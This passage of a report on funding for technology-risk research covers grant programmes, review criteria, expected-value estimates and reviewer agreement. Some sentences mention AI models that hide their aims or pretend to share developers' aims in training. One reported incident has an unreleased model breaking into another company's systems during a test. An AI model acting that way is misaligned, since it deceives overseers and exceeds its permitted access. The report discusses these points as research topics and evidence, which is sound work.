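Together these programmes had made 1,473 grants worth about $11.9 million. Excluding Seed Grants, they had made 1,454 grants worth $10.4 million, compared with the 1,276 grants and $9.15 million that Manifund reported at the start of the month. If both counts cover the same programmes, BlueDot made nearly 180 grants in about three weeks. Career Transition Grants accounted for only 6 per cent of all grants but 45 per cent of the money, so BlueDot is no longer mainly a source of a few hundred dollars for students.

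BlueDot's alumni don't seem to be its main donors. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $25,649,888 in general support for BlueDot in June 2025, more than twice what BlueDot had awarded in grants by November 2026. BlueDot can also spend general support on courses and staff, so the entry doesn't show how much of it reached grantees.

BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* have also become more generous. They now offer up to $20,000 and can cover a person's time and living costs, which the 2024 rules generally excluded. BlueDot pays a lump sum after the grantee submits a claim and passes any required checks. Grantees send a short report within 60 days of finishing.

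BlueDot supervises Career Transition Grants much more closely. Grantees work on the transition full-time, without another job, and send a brief update every week. They also meet regularly with a member of staff to decide whether to continue, change or narrow the plan. Anyone who finds a full-time job returns any unspent money. The application form takes 45 minutes to fill in, which is short for grants that average $63,000, and BlueDot seems to have moved some of the checking from before the grant to after it.

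BlueDot asks applicants what a grant would change, for example whether it would let them start sooner or work full-time. They don't have to prove that they would stay in their old careers without the money. This is sensible, since few people can honestly say that a career change would be impossible without one particular funder, but it also makes it easier for applicants to justify grants they could have managed without.

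### Alumni as donors

The University of Chicago's business school used gifts from its alumni to start a competitive fund for AI research. Chicago Booth's *Early-Stage Center Research* describes five projects by its professors and junior researchers:

- Joshua Conrad Jackson studies how different social media algorithms affect users' behaviour and political views during a US election. He assigns the algorithms at random, including one designed to reduce polarisation.
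- Anders Humlum is running two surveys on who uses AI chatbots at work, one of which tests whether a free month of ChatGPT Plus leads under-represented groups to keep using it.
- Giovanni Compiani uses text and images from shopping websites to estimate how demand responds to prices.
- Killian Huber is extracting companies' expectations about commodity prices from transcripts of their calls with investors.
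- Alexander Todorov's laboratory studies individual tastes in food.

Of the five, only Jackson's experiment comes close to research on a technology risk, because it tests a possible social harm and a way to reduce it. Humlum's work could help people understand unequal access to AI, but it is mainly about adoption. The other three use AI as a research tool.

The Booth competition aimed to "drive innovation in AI across Booth", and the school never presented it as a safety programme. Alumni who give to a business school presumably want to support what the school does well. Their money would go to risk research if they or the university set aside a fund for it. The competition also lacks the main advantage of an alumni network for a funder. Alumni give the money and current researchers receive it, so the donors' years at the school provide no information about the applicants.

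### How rare these calls are

Few alumni networks issue funding calls on technology risk. Mozilla's has ended, and BlueDot has opened its grants to people outside its network. Other alumni calls are much like Mozilla's, offering small sums for collaboration, but they cover different subjects.

The Europaeum, a network of European universities, offered up to three awards to alumni of its Scholars' Programme for projects on European policy in general. Its *Call for Applications* (2025) set a maximum of €10,000 but stated that projects costing €3,000 to €5,000 had a better chance. Each project had to include alumni from at least two year groups and more than one university. DIGIT, a research school, similarly offered money for workshops, career days and study groups in its *Alumni networking opportunities*.

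Alumni networks tend to fund workshops rather than research because $150,000 can pay for ten or more workshops, or perhaps one researcher for a year. Workshops also better suit an organisation that aims to keep hundreds of former fellows in touch. To pay for much research, a network would need a much larger budget or a wealthy backer like BlueDot's.

### Scholarly institutes and professional societies

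Scholarly and professional bodies also fund people in their own circles, but are more likely to want research. On 10 December 2025, the Institute for Humane Studies (IHS), an American organisation that supports scholarship on free societies, published *Debating AI Existential Risk*, a call about whether advanced AI threatens humanity's survival. It invited academics, especially in the social sciences and humanities, to study the social, political or economic steps by which such a disaster might or might not happen. For instance, a historian could examine how earlier societies adopted a dangerous technology, or an economist could ask whether companies would hand control to an unreliable system.

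The institute would normally pay no more than $5,000, but might pay more for outstanding projects. $5,000 would cover an archive visit, a small workshop or a modest survey, but little of a scholar's salary. The institute reviewed proposals as they arrived and gave priority to those received by 2 March 2026. Applicants had to promise a clear result, such as an academic publication or a newsletter, and used the institute's form for research expenses.

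The call's wording leans towards doubt. IHS stressed the limits of prediction, and in its *Requests for Proposals* (2025), which announced this call and two others, programme manager Paul Matzko wrote that the proposed routes to disaster needed "further exploration and challenge". A scholar who thinks the danger is real could still apply, but might reasonably wonder how welcome her conclusion would be.

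IHS has its own views on technology. One of the other two calls was about energy, and its manager wrote that more data centres were needed to power advances in AI. These views don't make the research it funds wrong. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call started from the opposite concern, with subjects such as models that hide their real aims, and probably attracted people who already took the danger seriously. Sceptical work is useful to all sides if it tests a specific step in the argument, because finding a weak step would change which research deserves money. At $5,000 a project, IHS can pay for only a small part of that work.

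In 2025, the Society of Actuaries sought longer partnerships with universities through a call covering both AI risk management and new AI tools for actuaries. It expected to fund up to three projects over 24 months at each chosen university. Research on AI risk management might examine how actuaries could build or use catalogues of AI risks, or apply the profession's usual methods for identifying and reducing risk.

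Universities sent the CVs of the main researchers, an overview of their relevant programmes, and examples of past projects with costs and timetables. They did not have to submit a finished research plan. The society would then choose the topics with its partners. This is close to what an alumni funder does, except that the society's evidence came from work for other organisations.

The timetable was short for an academic call. Universities had until 1 August to say they intended to apply and until 22 August to send a proposal, and the society expected to reply by 5 September. It planned to choose among the proposals much as it did for its risk survey, through an oversight group and with its leadership's approval, and it could consult other experts. The selection was not final until the society and the researcher had signed a letter of agreement.

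Since the society generally pays no overhead, a university that usually adds 50 per cent to research costs would have to cover $50,000 itself on a $100,000 project, which some administrators will refuse to do. The society planned to keep the copyright and publish the results, and researchers had to agree to help promote them, for example in a webcast or an article. The society could also redirect a project. These terms are closer to a contract for useful reports than to a typical research grant. They suit a body that wants better tools for its members, but are less suitable for research whose conclusions might be unwelcome or whose subject has no obvious use in insurance.

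Professional societies can fund work on emerging technology without requiring it to address risks. In 2025, the IEEE Computer Society, a professional body for computing, usually offered grants of $5,000 to $25,000, with a maximum of $50,000 for one or two larger projects (*Grants for Emerging Technology Activities*). At least one member of each team had to belong to the society or its parent body, the IEEE. The society regards a technology as emerging if existing society activities don't yet cover it adequately, and work on ethics, security or social effects could qualify.

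The society's 2025 projects included a computer vision summer school in Africa, a virtual museum of programming languages and a fashion show designed with generative AI. None of the six listed project titles clearly refers to research on risk. The society also expects volunteers to do the work. Budgets can include indirect facilities costs but not pay for individuals, so a grant could not be used to employ a researcher.

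### Beginners and outsiders

These funders may keep choosing people like their existing members. People who have taken the same course have read the same authors and learned the same account of which problems matter. If the teacher then funds them, mistakes in the course can carry over into their research. Alumni who recommend each other can make this worse, even if each recommendation is honest.

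BlueDot's first 77 grants are weak evidence of such a bias because, although most went to participants and facilitators, BlueDot had designed the scheme for them. Its present policy is more relevant. People can apply without having taken a course, but BlueDot tells applicants for Rapid Grants that they are more likely to succeed if they are course participants, alumni, facilitators or active members of the AI safety or biosecurity community. BlueDot may prefer people it knows, or those people may submit better plans.

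One argument for these networks is that they take chances on beginners whom large funders overlook. A beginner has no research record and may be unable to build one without money for computing time. A foundation grantmaker with tens of millions of dollars to spend can't devote a day to a $300 request. BlueDot can pay for a beginner's experiment and look at the result. If most of its early grants had produced nothing, it would have lost less than $50,000.

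Large funders do look beyond people they know. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's staff write that much of their success in finding founders came from people outside their immediate networks. But they were looking for people who could build large organisations, and that search does little to help someone find out whether she is any good at research.

The defence is convincing about inexperience but not about similarity to the funder, because a course participant can be new to research and still share the funder's assumptions, language and social circle. The beginners who gain most from an alumni programme have already heard of the course, won a place and found time to take it. Career Transition Grants also require evidence of recent action, which people who can afford to work unpaid can produce more easily. Rapid Grants can now cover living costs,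 so one could pay for that initial work.

A network's geographic reach depends largely on how its organisers recruited people. Five of Mozilla's 13 alumni grants went to people or groups in Africa or Latin America because Mozilla had selected them for earlier fellowships and awards. An alumni-only rule can therefore produce geographically varied grantees, but it excludes anyone not selected for the earlier programmes. BlueDot accepts applications from people outside its network but cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including China and India, which together have about a third of the world's people.

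BlueDot's published totals don't separate its former students from outsiders, so readers can't tell how far the programme has opened up. Acceptance rates for the two groups would help but wouldn't be conclusive, because the applications may differ in quality. A better test would take the alumni and outsiders who only just got funding and compare how they did a year later. If the outsiders usually did better, BlueDot would probably be setting too high a bar for them. It has made more than 1,300 rapid grants, so it may already have enough cases to try this if it kept its reviewers' original scores.

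## What reviewers are asked to judge

Most calls for proposals on technology risk include a rough list of what reviewers will look for. These lists differ in length and wording, but they mostly draw on the same eight criteria.

### Eight common criteria

Importance is the good that would follow if the work succeeded. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria*, a guide for people seeking funding to study cooperation between AI systems, it means the value of the results to society, so work that impresses other specialists but does little for society may rank low. To be a top priority for the foundation, work should also be likely to help people build more cooperative AI.

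Grantmakers often assess a problem's importance together with its tractability (the chance that more work on it will make progress) and its neglectedness (how little work others are doing on it). According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a notice for a fellowship with the funder's technical team, fellows may interview outside experts and write assessments of all three for projects the team is thinking of starting.

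A grantmaker can define importance, tractability and neglectedness so that multiplying them gives the good done per dollar. Importance is the good from solving 1 per cent of the problem, tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1 per cent rise in resources would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar raises resources. In 2024 Coefficient Giving estimated that donors worried about catastrophic AI risks gave less than $200 million a year in total, compared with about $10 billion for climate change in 2022. It wasn't sure how comparable the two figures were. If they are, a $200,000 grant would raise the AI total by at least 0.1 per cent and the climate total by 0.002 per cent. The grant would do more good in AI unless importance multiplied by tractability were at least fifty times higher for climate work.

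The counterfactual is narrower than neglectedness because it concerns one project rather than a whole field. A good project in a crowded field may still have no other funder. The Cooperative AI Foundation includes a counterfactual question under neglectedness when it asks whether very similar work would soon happen anyway. Several research groups often race to solve the same problem, for example, and the foundation sees less reason to fund another. A reviewer who marks a project down because its field is crowded, and again because another funder might pay, is partly counting the same fact twice.

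A credible path to lower risk, which funders often call a theory of change, explains who will use the results and what they will do differently.

Reviewers judge a team by its skills, its past results and the time its members can give. For its governance call, Coefficient Giving also wanted people who make sensible decisions under uncertainty and pay attention to how large an effect is. It would consider researchers without a track record if their project was especially promising and well defined, and suggested that they name experienced advisers. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's early-career track, reviewers also consider how much the grant would help a promising researcher's career, so a modest project could win funding because of what its author may do later.

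In most calls, reviewers judge only whether the budget suits the work. It is harder to judge whether the project would do more good per dollar than the alternatives. Coefficient's governance staff also considered burdens on other people, such as the time evaluators and collaborators would spend.

The last criterion is harm from the work itself, for instance if it helps someone build a more dangerous AI system.

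### How six calls word their criteria

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) has the strictest wording on the path to lower risk, though it deals with nuclear dangers rather than AI safety. Published on 2 April, it invited applications to the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of funders that includes Carnegie, Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge. The table compares it with Coefficient's two AI calls, the Cooperative AI Foundation's own criteria and two other calls from 2026. These are the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the joint call with Schmidt Sciences and Google DeepMind that closed in August, and the *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that runs research hubs.

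| Call | Path to lower risk | What others would do | Harm from the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical AI safety | "we may ask you to connect your proposal to these motivations" | No general criterion | No general criterion |
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | "a plausible strategy for reducing the likelihood and/or severity" of catastrophe | Projects under $200,000 a year should "ideally be funded by other funders" | "significant potential failure modes and downside risks" |
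| Carnegie Corporation of New York and partners, nuclear risk | "a clear, plausible link between proposed activities and lower risk outcomes" | How the project will "differ from or build upon existing efforts" | Greater transparency must not "inadvertently increase" nuclear risk |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, own grants | "how important would the results be from a societal perspective?" | "how likely is it that very similar work would happen soon anyway?" | "contributing to development of more dangerous systems" |
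| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners, joint call | "meaningfully improve our ability to understand, evaluate, or control risks" | "a clear market, coordination, or incentive failure" | No separate criterion |
| Foresight Institute, AI coordination | "the extent to which the project can reduce existential risks associated with AI" | No separate criterion | No separate criterion |

The technical call covered general criteria most briefly because Open Philanthropy had already made many of the judgements when it chose its research areas and marked its favourites. Applicants to the joint call instead had to explain why companies wouldn't solve the problem on their own, which is the usual economic case for outside funding of safety research.

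### Fixed rules and matters of judgement

None of the six calls gives points or weights for its general criteria. The Cooperative AI Foundation says that proposals with commercial value are less likely to "score well" on neglectedness, so its reviewers may give marks, but it publishes no scale. Coefficient's governance staff and the sponsors of the joint call judge proposals "holistically", so an excellent team might make up for a vague budget.

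Other conditions are pass or fail. The nuclear consortium caps indirect costs at 15 per cent, and Foresight caps them at 10 per cent of direct research costs. Under the joint call, a company can be a partner but can't lead a project, and nobody can use the money for lobbying. Foresight requires grantees to make their code, data and results public. For the technical call, Open Philanthropy gave each research area its own eligibility criteria and a separate list of "nice-to-haves".

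Even a proposal that meets every criterion can fail if the funder raises its standard. By October 2024, Coefficient Giving's governance call had brought in more strong applications than its staff could handle. The funder kept the call open and the criteria unchanged, but began to reject some proposals that it would previously have taken further.

Coefficient's governance staff judged the short first application mainly on theory of change, track record and strategic judgement, and left project risks, cost and scale for the full review. This gave good ideas with poor budgets a chance, but an applicant might spend several more hours on a full proposal before anyone looked closely at possible harmful side effects.

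### The path from a project to lower nuclear risk

The nuclear consortium requires applicants to name a specific risk and explain why it makes nuclear use or escalation more likely. Applicants then describe their activities, the outputs, the people they want to influence and the changes they expect those people to make. Most answers have a limit of 150 words or fewer.

Suppose a university team wants to run a crisis exercise about a cyberattack on the satellites that warn of missile launches. The exercise is an activity, and a report on it is an output. The team would also have to say which officials would read the report, how it would reach them and what those officials might change, such as the procedure for checking an alarm with the other side. A better check would make a government less likely to mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war.

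The consortium gives low priority to academic publishing as an end in itself, to meetings with no expected effect on policy or practice, and to training that doesn't show how trainees will gain influence. In its 2026 biosecurity call, Coefficient Giving similarly encouraged applicants who would judge their success by a concrete real-world result.

A plan can sound plausible at every step and still be unlikely to work. If the crisis exercise needs five things to go right, and each has a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the plan has about a 17 per cent chance of working. Reviewers who ask only whether each step makes sense will tend to overrate long plans.

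The consortium also asks what relationships applicants already have with the people they hope to influence. This helps reviewers spot reports that nobody will read, but it favours established institutes. In other ways the call is more open than Carnegie's in 2025, because individuals and foreign organisations can apply directly. It offers small grants of $50,000 to $200,000 to try out ideas, and large ones of up to $1 million. The members don't have to agree on a project before one of them can fund it, so an applicant with an unusual idea needs to convince only one funder.

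### A worked estimate

Reviewers have to combine these judgements to rank proposals by expected impact per dollar, as the Future of Life Institute's panel did in 2015. A hypothetical example shows how such an estimate works.

A team asks for $200,000 to write software that helps DNA manufacturers spot orders for parts of dangerous viruses. The reviewer guesses that there is a 1 per cent chance of an engineered pandemic killing 10 million people in the next ten years, an expected loss of 100,000 lives. She thinks the software would cut that risk by a thousandth if it works and manufacturers adopt it, saving an expected 100 lives. She gives the project a 20 per cent chance of success, and puts the chance that another funder would pay if hers refused at 50 per cent.

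Expected lives saved = chance of success × lives saved if it succeeds × chance that nobody else would pay

= 0.2 × 100 × 0.5 = 10

The cost is therefore $20,000 per life. The reviewer is comparing the software with five other $200,000 projects to fight pandemics, which she expects to save 16, 12, 9, 7 and 3 lives. She is sure nobody else would fund those five. The software comes third, and her foundation has only $400,000, enough for the top two. Only her guess about other funders changes in the next table.

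| Chance that another funder would pay | Expected lives saved | Cost per life | Rank among six projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 18 | $11,100 | First |
| 30 per cent | 14 | $14,300 | Second |
| 50 per cent | 10 | $20,000 | Third |
| 70 per cent | 6 | $33,300 | Fifth |

A respected team that has only just started looking for money may well find it elsewhere, while a team that several funders have refused probably won't. Coefficient advises governance projects under $200,000 a year to try other funders first, and a rejection elsewhere helps its staff estimate what would happen without their grant. But refusals may also mean that other reviewers saw a flaw, in which case the reviewer should also lower their estimate of the project's chance of success.

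Coefficient's experience suggests that good projects do not always find a donor. In 2024 it noted that the other philanthropists it advised collectively did not act on most of its recommendations.

The formula also leaves out what the other funder would do with its money. If the reviewer's foundation pays for the software, the other funder can spend its $200,000 on something else. If that would save 6 lives, the grant deserves credit for another 3, because there was a 50 per cent chance that the other funder would have paid for the software. This raises the software's total to 13 lives and moves it into second place, so it gets the money after all.

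She has even less evidence for her guess about how much the software would reduce the risk. Another expert could easily think that a thousandth is ten times too high or too low. The software would save one life on average and rank last if the reduction were a ten-thousandth, but it would save 100 and rank first by a wide margin if the reduction were a hundredth.

The 1 per cent chance of a pandemic does not affect this ranking, because all six projects address the same danger and halving its probability would halve every estimate. The figure does matter when the foundation compares pandemics with a different problem.

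### Why these judgements are hard to check

Ten years later, the reviewer still wouldn't know whether she had been right. If the risk was 1 per cent, there was a 99 per cent chance of no pandemic without her grant, and even a programme that halved the risk would raise this only to 99.5 per cent. So she would most likely see no pandemic whatever she funded. A pandemic wouldn't prove her wrong either, because the software was only meant to remove a small part of the risk. She could find out whether the software worked and who used it, but not how many lives it saved.

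In a note to its technical call, Open Philanthropy warned that fundamental research often takes many years or even decades to produce usable methods, but it wanted to fund such work anyway because there might be enough time. Foresight expects AI that rivals human abilities to arrive soon, and prefers projects with concrete results within one to three years. Two reviewers who agree about the quality of a theoretical project could therefore reach opposite decisions because they disagree about when the danger will come.

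Safety research may also speed up the technology. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell. One task listed in Coefficient Giving's technical call was capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. Testers need this to find dangerous abilities, but a company could use the same methods to improve its products. It is hard to predict which use will matter more, and often hard to tell afterwards, because the company might have found the method without help.

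A small chance of harm can change a project's ranking. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that attackers will learn from the published DNA software how to disguise their orders, and that 100 people will die as a result. Suppose also that there is a 50 per cent chance that another funder would have supported the project and caused the same harm. The grant would then add 2.5 expected deaths, which lowers the project's original estimate from 10 lives to 7.5 and moves it from third place to fourth. Foresight's rule that grantees publish everything makes their work easier to check, but it also makes it harder for them to withhold a result that could help an attacker.

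Nuclear monitoring can backfire. If better satellite analysis let one country find another's hidden missiles, the second country might fear losing them in a surprise attack and be more willing to launch them in a crisis. The consortium therefore wants applicants to explain why more transparency would lower the risk.

### Which risks should count

Reviewers can agree on every number in a pandemic estimate and still disagree about whether to spend money on pandemics. Funders of technology research disagree in the same way about whether to spend money on catastrophic risks or more familiar harms.

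The case for concentrating on catastrophe depends on scale. Coefficient Giving considers it plausible that rapid progress in AI could lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, to AI systems that help people make biological weapons, or to change so fast that it upsets governments and the balance of power. It added in its announcement of the biosecurity call that well-meaning scientists might cause a disaster by creating mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. When millions of lives are at stake, even a small cut in the risk can be worth more than a complete solution to a lesser problem. Some of these outcomes would also be permanent, unlike a school's choice of bad software, which it can reverse after a year.

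Ten foundations announced Humanity AI in 2025 with a commitment of $500 million. In its account of the launch, the MacArthur Foundation argued that AI could meet human needs or erode them, depending on who builds it, who benefits and whose values shape it. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists Ford and MacArthur among the founders, along with the Mellon and Mozilla foundations, Omidyar Network and five others.

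Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a pooled fund for the group. In its first round, in May 2026, the fund gave $8 million to grantees and set aside $10 million for an open call, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Together these come to about 4 per cent of the $500 million.

Humanity AI opened its call on 10 September 2026, inviting non-profits in the United States to propose work on education, jobs and the economy, or the arts and humanities (Humanity AI, 2026). Projects could influence how people govern AI, build AI on a community's own terms, or challenge AI that doesn't serve the community. If a project depends on AI models, Humanity AI prefers models that anyone can download and run.

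Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) requires the people most affected to lead the work, which means setting the goals and shaping the approach as well as doing the work. It also seeks applicants who have never thought of themselves as having a part in AI. By contrast, Coefficient told governance applicants that familiarity with the thinking behind its AI grants would probably improve their chances, although it also expected to fund people who disagreed with its staff. A teachers' union with a plan for AI in classrooms would suit the first call but probably fail the second, even if the plan was good.

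One argument for focusing on present harms is that people can observe them. A union can ask its members within a year whether a new scheduling system has made their work worse. The case is also partly about who has the right to decide, which a count of lives saved doesn't measure. "Present" is a loose label, though, because Humanity AI also worries about jobs that AI has not yet replaced. The Ford Foundation says that the communities closest to AI's impact often see most clearly what a fairer future requires. That is more convincing for risks such as workplace monitoring, which warehouse workers experience daily, than for risks such as an attack with an engineered virus, which no community has lived through.

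A third group doubts that the catastrophic mechanisms are real. The Institute for Humane Studies funded such work, inviting scholars to challenge each step from advanced AI to human extinction. Funders who worry about catastrophe accept part of the criticism. Coefficient Giving said that the form of misbehaviour that most concerned it was speculative, and that its reasons for expecting AI systems to develop harmful goals were plausible but not conclusive.

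The doubt matters because the estimate depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Suppose the foundation could spend its $200,000 on a different problem and save two lives for certain. If the chance of the pandemic is 1 per cent, the DNA software saves ten lives on average and is five times better. If the chance is 0.2 per cent, the two are equal. If it is 0.01 per cent, the software saves a tenth of a life on average and the alternative is twenty times better. No such pandemic is on record, so reviewers can't use past events to determine which of the three figures is right, and someone who imagines a large enough disaster can justify almost any project this way.

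Researchers can, however, test some of the steps separately. They can check whether a model pretends to share its developers' aims during training, or whether it helps an expert work with a dangerous pathogen. Real incidents also provide evidence. Foresight's call mentions that in the summer of 2026 an unreleased AI model broke into another company's systems during a test. The case makes it harder to dismiss accidents with powerful AI as imaginary, but it does not come close to showing that such a system would try to take control from people.

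These tests are also useful to sceptics, since finding that a feared behaviour doesn't occur would be a reason to spend the money elsewhere. Open Philanthropy hoped its technical grants would clarify the danger as well as reduce it. But it set a higher bar for conceptual research, so a sceptic proposing to develop an argument would have found it harder to get funding than one proposing an experiment.

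Some work could appeal to funders on both sides. In autumn 2026 the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Humanity AI's open call offered the same sum. Astralis wanted more democratic countries to have a say in AI, and Humanity AI wanted the same for workers, students and artists. A project that gave outsiders more power over AI companies might fit either aim, but the applicant would have to explain differently to each funder what could go wrong without it.

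## Who reviews proposals, and how far reviewers agree

Two reviewers can apply the same criteria to the same proposal and disagree about whether to fund it, so the decision depends partly on who reviews it, how many reviewers there are, and who has the final say. Funders of technology-risk research mostly rely on programme officers, panels of outside experts or individual regrantors, and some combine them.

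### Programme officers

A programme officer handles an application from first reading to recommendation. She rejects the weakest short applications, asks the other applicants for full proposals, and discusses their plans and budgets with them. She may also consult outside experts or people who have worked with an applicant. If she is convinced, she writes a recommendation with the case for the grant, her doubts and a suggested amount. A senior colleague, a board or the donor then approves or refuses the grant.

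The people above the officer can veto a grant she wants, but they seldom see the applications she rejects, so her rejections get less scrutiny than her recommendations. The foundation usually keeps her recommendations private, and outsiders may see only a line in a database, such as Good Ventures' entry for its unlearning grant to Carnegie Mellon.

According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving promises decisions within three months on its two open calls for training, events and similar work. Decisions can be much faster if an officer makes the first approach, as when Coefficient approved Jacob Tsimerman's institute in 12 days.

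An officer with enough time can get to know a project better than an outside reviewer who spends an evening on it. Manifund argued in 2025 that officers at the largest funders were each responsible for hundreds of grants and were often too busy to help grantees. Manifund was promoting its own alternative, but Coefficient's account of its overloaded technical team is consistent with this.

### Expert panels and Foresight's two stages

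On a panel, several experts read the same proposal and score it separately. They then usually discuss it and may change their scores before the funder ranks the proposals. The panel doesn't always make the final decision. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, panels judge scientific merit, and then one of the agency's institutes reviews the proposal again and decides whether to fund it, according to *NIH peer review*.

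Panel members don't normally have a formal veto, but one low score can have the same effect. Members of the Long-Term Future Fund scored proposals and funded those that reached a certain average, according to a commenter on Manifund's 2023 announcement of its regranting programme who had worked on the fund. Suppose three people vote on a scale of 1 to 7 and a proposal needs an average of 5. Scores of 7, 6 and 5 average 6, so it passes. If the third person gives it 1 instead, the average falls to 4.7 and the proposal fails, although the other two still want to fund it.

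Panels produce more written evidence than a single officer does, because each member gives a score and often adds comments. They also take time to organise. In 2015, the Future of Life Institute took more than three months to go from inviting full proposals to announcing its choices.

The Foresight Institute combines staff screening with outside advice. Under its earlier Secure AI Grant, staff checked proposals for fit and quality, then sent the strong ones to technical advisers. Foresight sometimes followed up with written questions or a short call. It aimed to decide within eight weeks of each quarterly deadline.

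Foresight Institute's 2026 call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, kept this procedure but allowed about three months for review. Applications closed on 31 October, so applicants could expect an answer around the end of January 2027. They could also let Foresight share their proposals with Lightcone Commons, which might find them another funder.

Foresight's staff can reject a proposal before any adviser sees it. The call doesn't specify whether advisers score proposals, vote or only comment, so the final decision presumably stays with Foresight. There are too many unsuccessful applicants for Foresight to give individual feedback, so they can't tell whether a specialist found a flaw in their method or a staff member thought the subject didn't fit.

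### Regrantors and one-person funds

A Manifund regrantor chooses projects without a committee. She finds one through her contacts or on Manifund's website, talks to the people behind it, decides how much to give and writes an explanation. Manifund checks the grant and sends the money. In 2023 it expected most grants to take less than two weeks after the first conversation. By 2025 it could pay within a week of the recommendation if necessary.

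Manifund can veto a grant. According to *Process for selecting grantees*, by Manifold, the charity that runs Manifund, staff check that a grant is legal, benefits the public and fits the charity's mission. This check has little to do with whether the project is the best use of the money. In almost all cases, grantees also agree not to try to influence legislation.

Manifund's more important control is over who gets a budget. In 2025 it looked for people with a record of spotting good projects early, enough time to search for them, and contacts in places or subjects that other funders missed. It mostly avoided people who were already grantmakers. Each regrantor got at least $100,000 and would ideally spend at least five hours a month on the work. At those minimums, a regrantor handles about $1,700 for each hour of work. Grantmakers on Coefficient's technical team were responsible for an average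 of $43 million each in 2025, or about $21,000 for each hour of full-time work.

*Regranting in 2026* claims that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This becomes less likely as a regrantor's budget grows and she runs out of projects she knows well.

Manifund publishes all its regrantors' grants. *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by mid-2026, worth $5.1 million and averaging about $15,400, from 22 regrantors to 201 projects. It includes reasons for many of the larger grants, but some are very short. For example, Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher, gave $100,000 to Apart Research, which trains people in AI safety, and the reason shown is a single sentence.

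Regrantors who can decide alone often consult other people. Joel Becker wrote that his colleagues had heavily influenced his view of Lyptus Research, a small group in Sydney to which he gave $150,000. Regrantors also back each other's choices. Five of them gave a total of $365,000 to Forethought, which studies how society might prepare for superintelligent AI. One of the five, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, had asked Forethought to apply and gave $200,000 of the total. Regrantors can read each other's public comments, so five grants to one project don't amount to five independent reviews.

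The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) gives one person control of several donors' money. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, founded it in 2023 to respond quickly to new opportunities. It has about one full-time employee and no open application form. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* reports that the fund has raised more than $30 million and committed more than 150 grants.

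One of Zhang's early grants began with a referral from someone connected with the UK AI Safety Institute, who had sent him strong candidates before. The institute had offered a researcher at an American university a short contract to help test AI models for dangerous capabilities, but it couldn't sponsor a visa for so short a job. Zhang did two reference checks, talked to the researcher and recommended a grant. Manifund looked into the researcher's background, approved the grant and took a 5 per cent fee. Zhang wanted to pay quickly, so the first public description was one sentence long, and he added his reasons later.

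AISTOF also makes grants through channels other than Manifund. Its Manifund page lists $4.6 million to 46 projects, so most of its grants lack even this short public record.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also lets individuals make fast grants. About 40 people, whom it calls Speculators, each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to grant, according to Manifund.

### How closely reviewers agree

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of reviewer agreement. It covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders from 2013 to 2024, all scored from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent). The researchers fixed their questions and methods before analysing the data, and used 89,284 of the reviews in the main analysis. On average, a reviewer's score was 0.57 points from the application's mean score.

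Even a difference this small can change the result when most applications get similar scores. Researchers therefore also measure reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications rather than from differences between reviewers or chance. They often treat 0.75 as good. The table gives the results for the three funders in the study that support only health research, each of which averaged between four and five reviewers per application.

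| Funder | Average distance from the mean score | Reliability of one reviewer | Reliability of the average score | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Kavli Trust | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Foundation Dam | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 14 |

Foundation Dam's reviewers gave scores that differed by the fewest points, but they had the lowest reliability. Its applications got the most similar scores, so even a small disagreement could change their order.

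Adding reviewers helps because individual errors partly cancel out. If one reviewer's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* reviewers is:

Reliability of the average = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If each reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.18, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of 14 reviewers' scores a reliability of about 0.75 (2.52 ÷ 3.34). Few funders could find 14 suitable reviewers for every application.

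Suppose Foundation Dam could fund one application in ten and asked a second group of reviewers, the same size as the first, to review them all. If the scores follow a bell curve, the second group would choose about a third of the first group's winners at a reliability of 0.50, and a little over 40 per cent at the Cancer Society's 0.65. A random draw would choose 10 per cent of them.

Some reviewers usually strayed further from their colleagues than others, but this explained only 3.1 per cent of the variation in disagreement, so replacing a few eccentric reviewers wouldn't solve the problem. Experts chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15 per cent more than other reviewers, though Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to agree more. Reviewers with more responsibility for assessing an application in depth disagreed about 6 per cent less. The funders didn't assign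 reviewers at random, so the experts may have received applications that were harder to judge.

Disagreement among reviewers can also be useful. Two similar reviewers may agree because both missed the same flaw, and a specialist may see a problem that others can't. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured forms to improve reliability only slightly.

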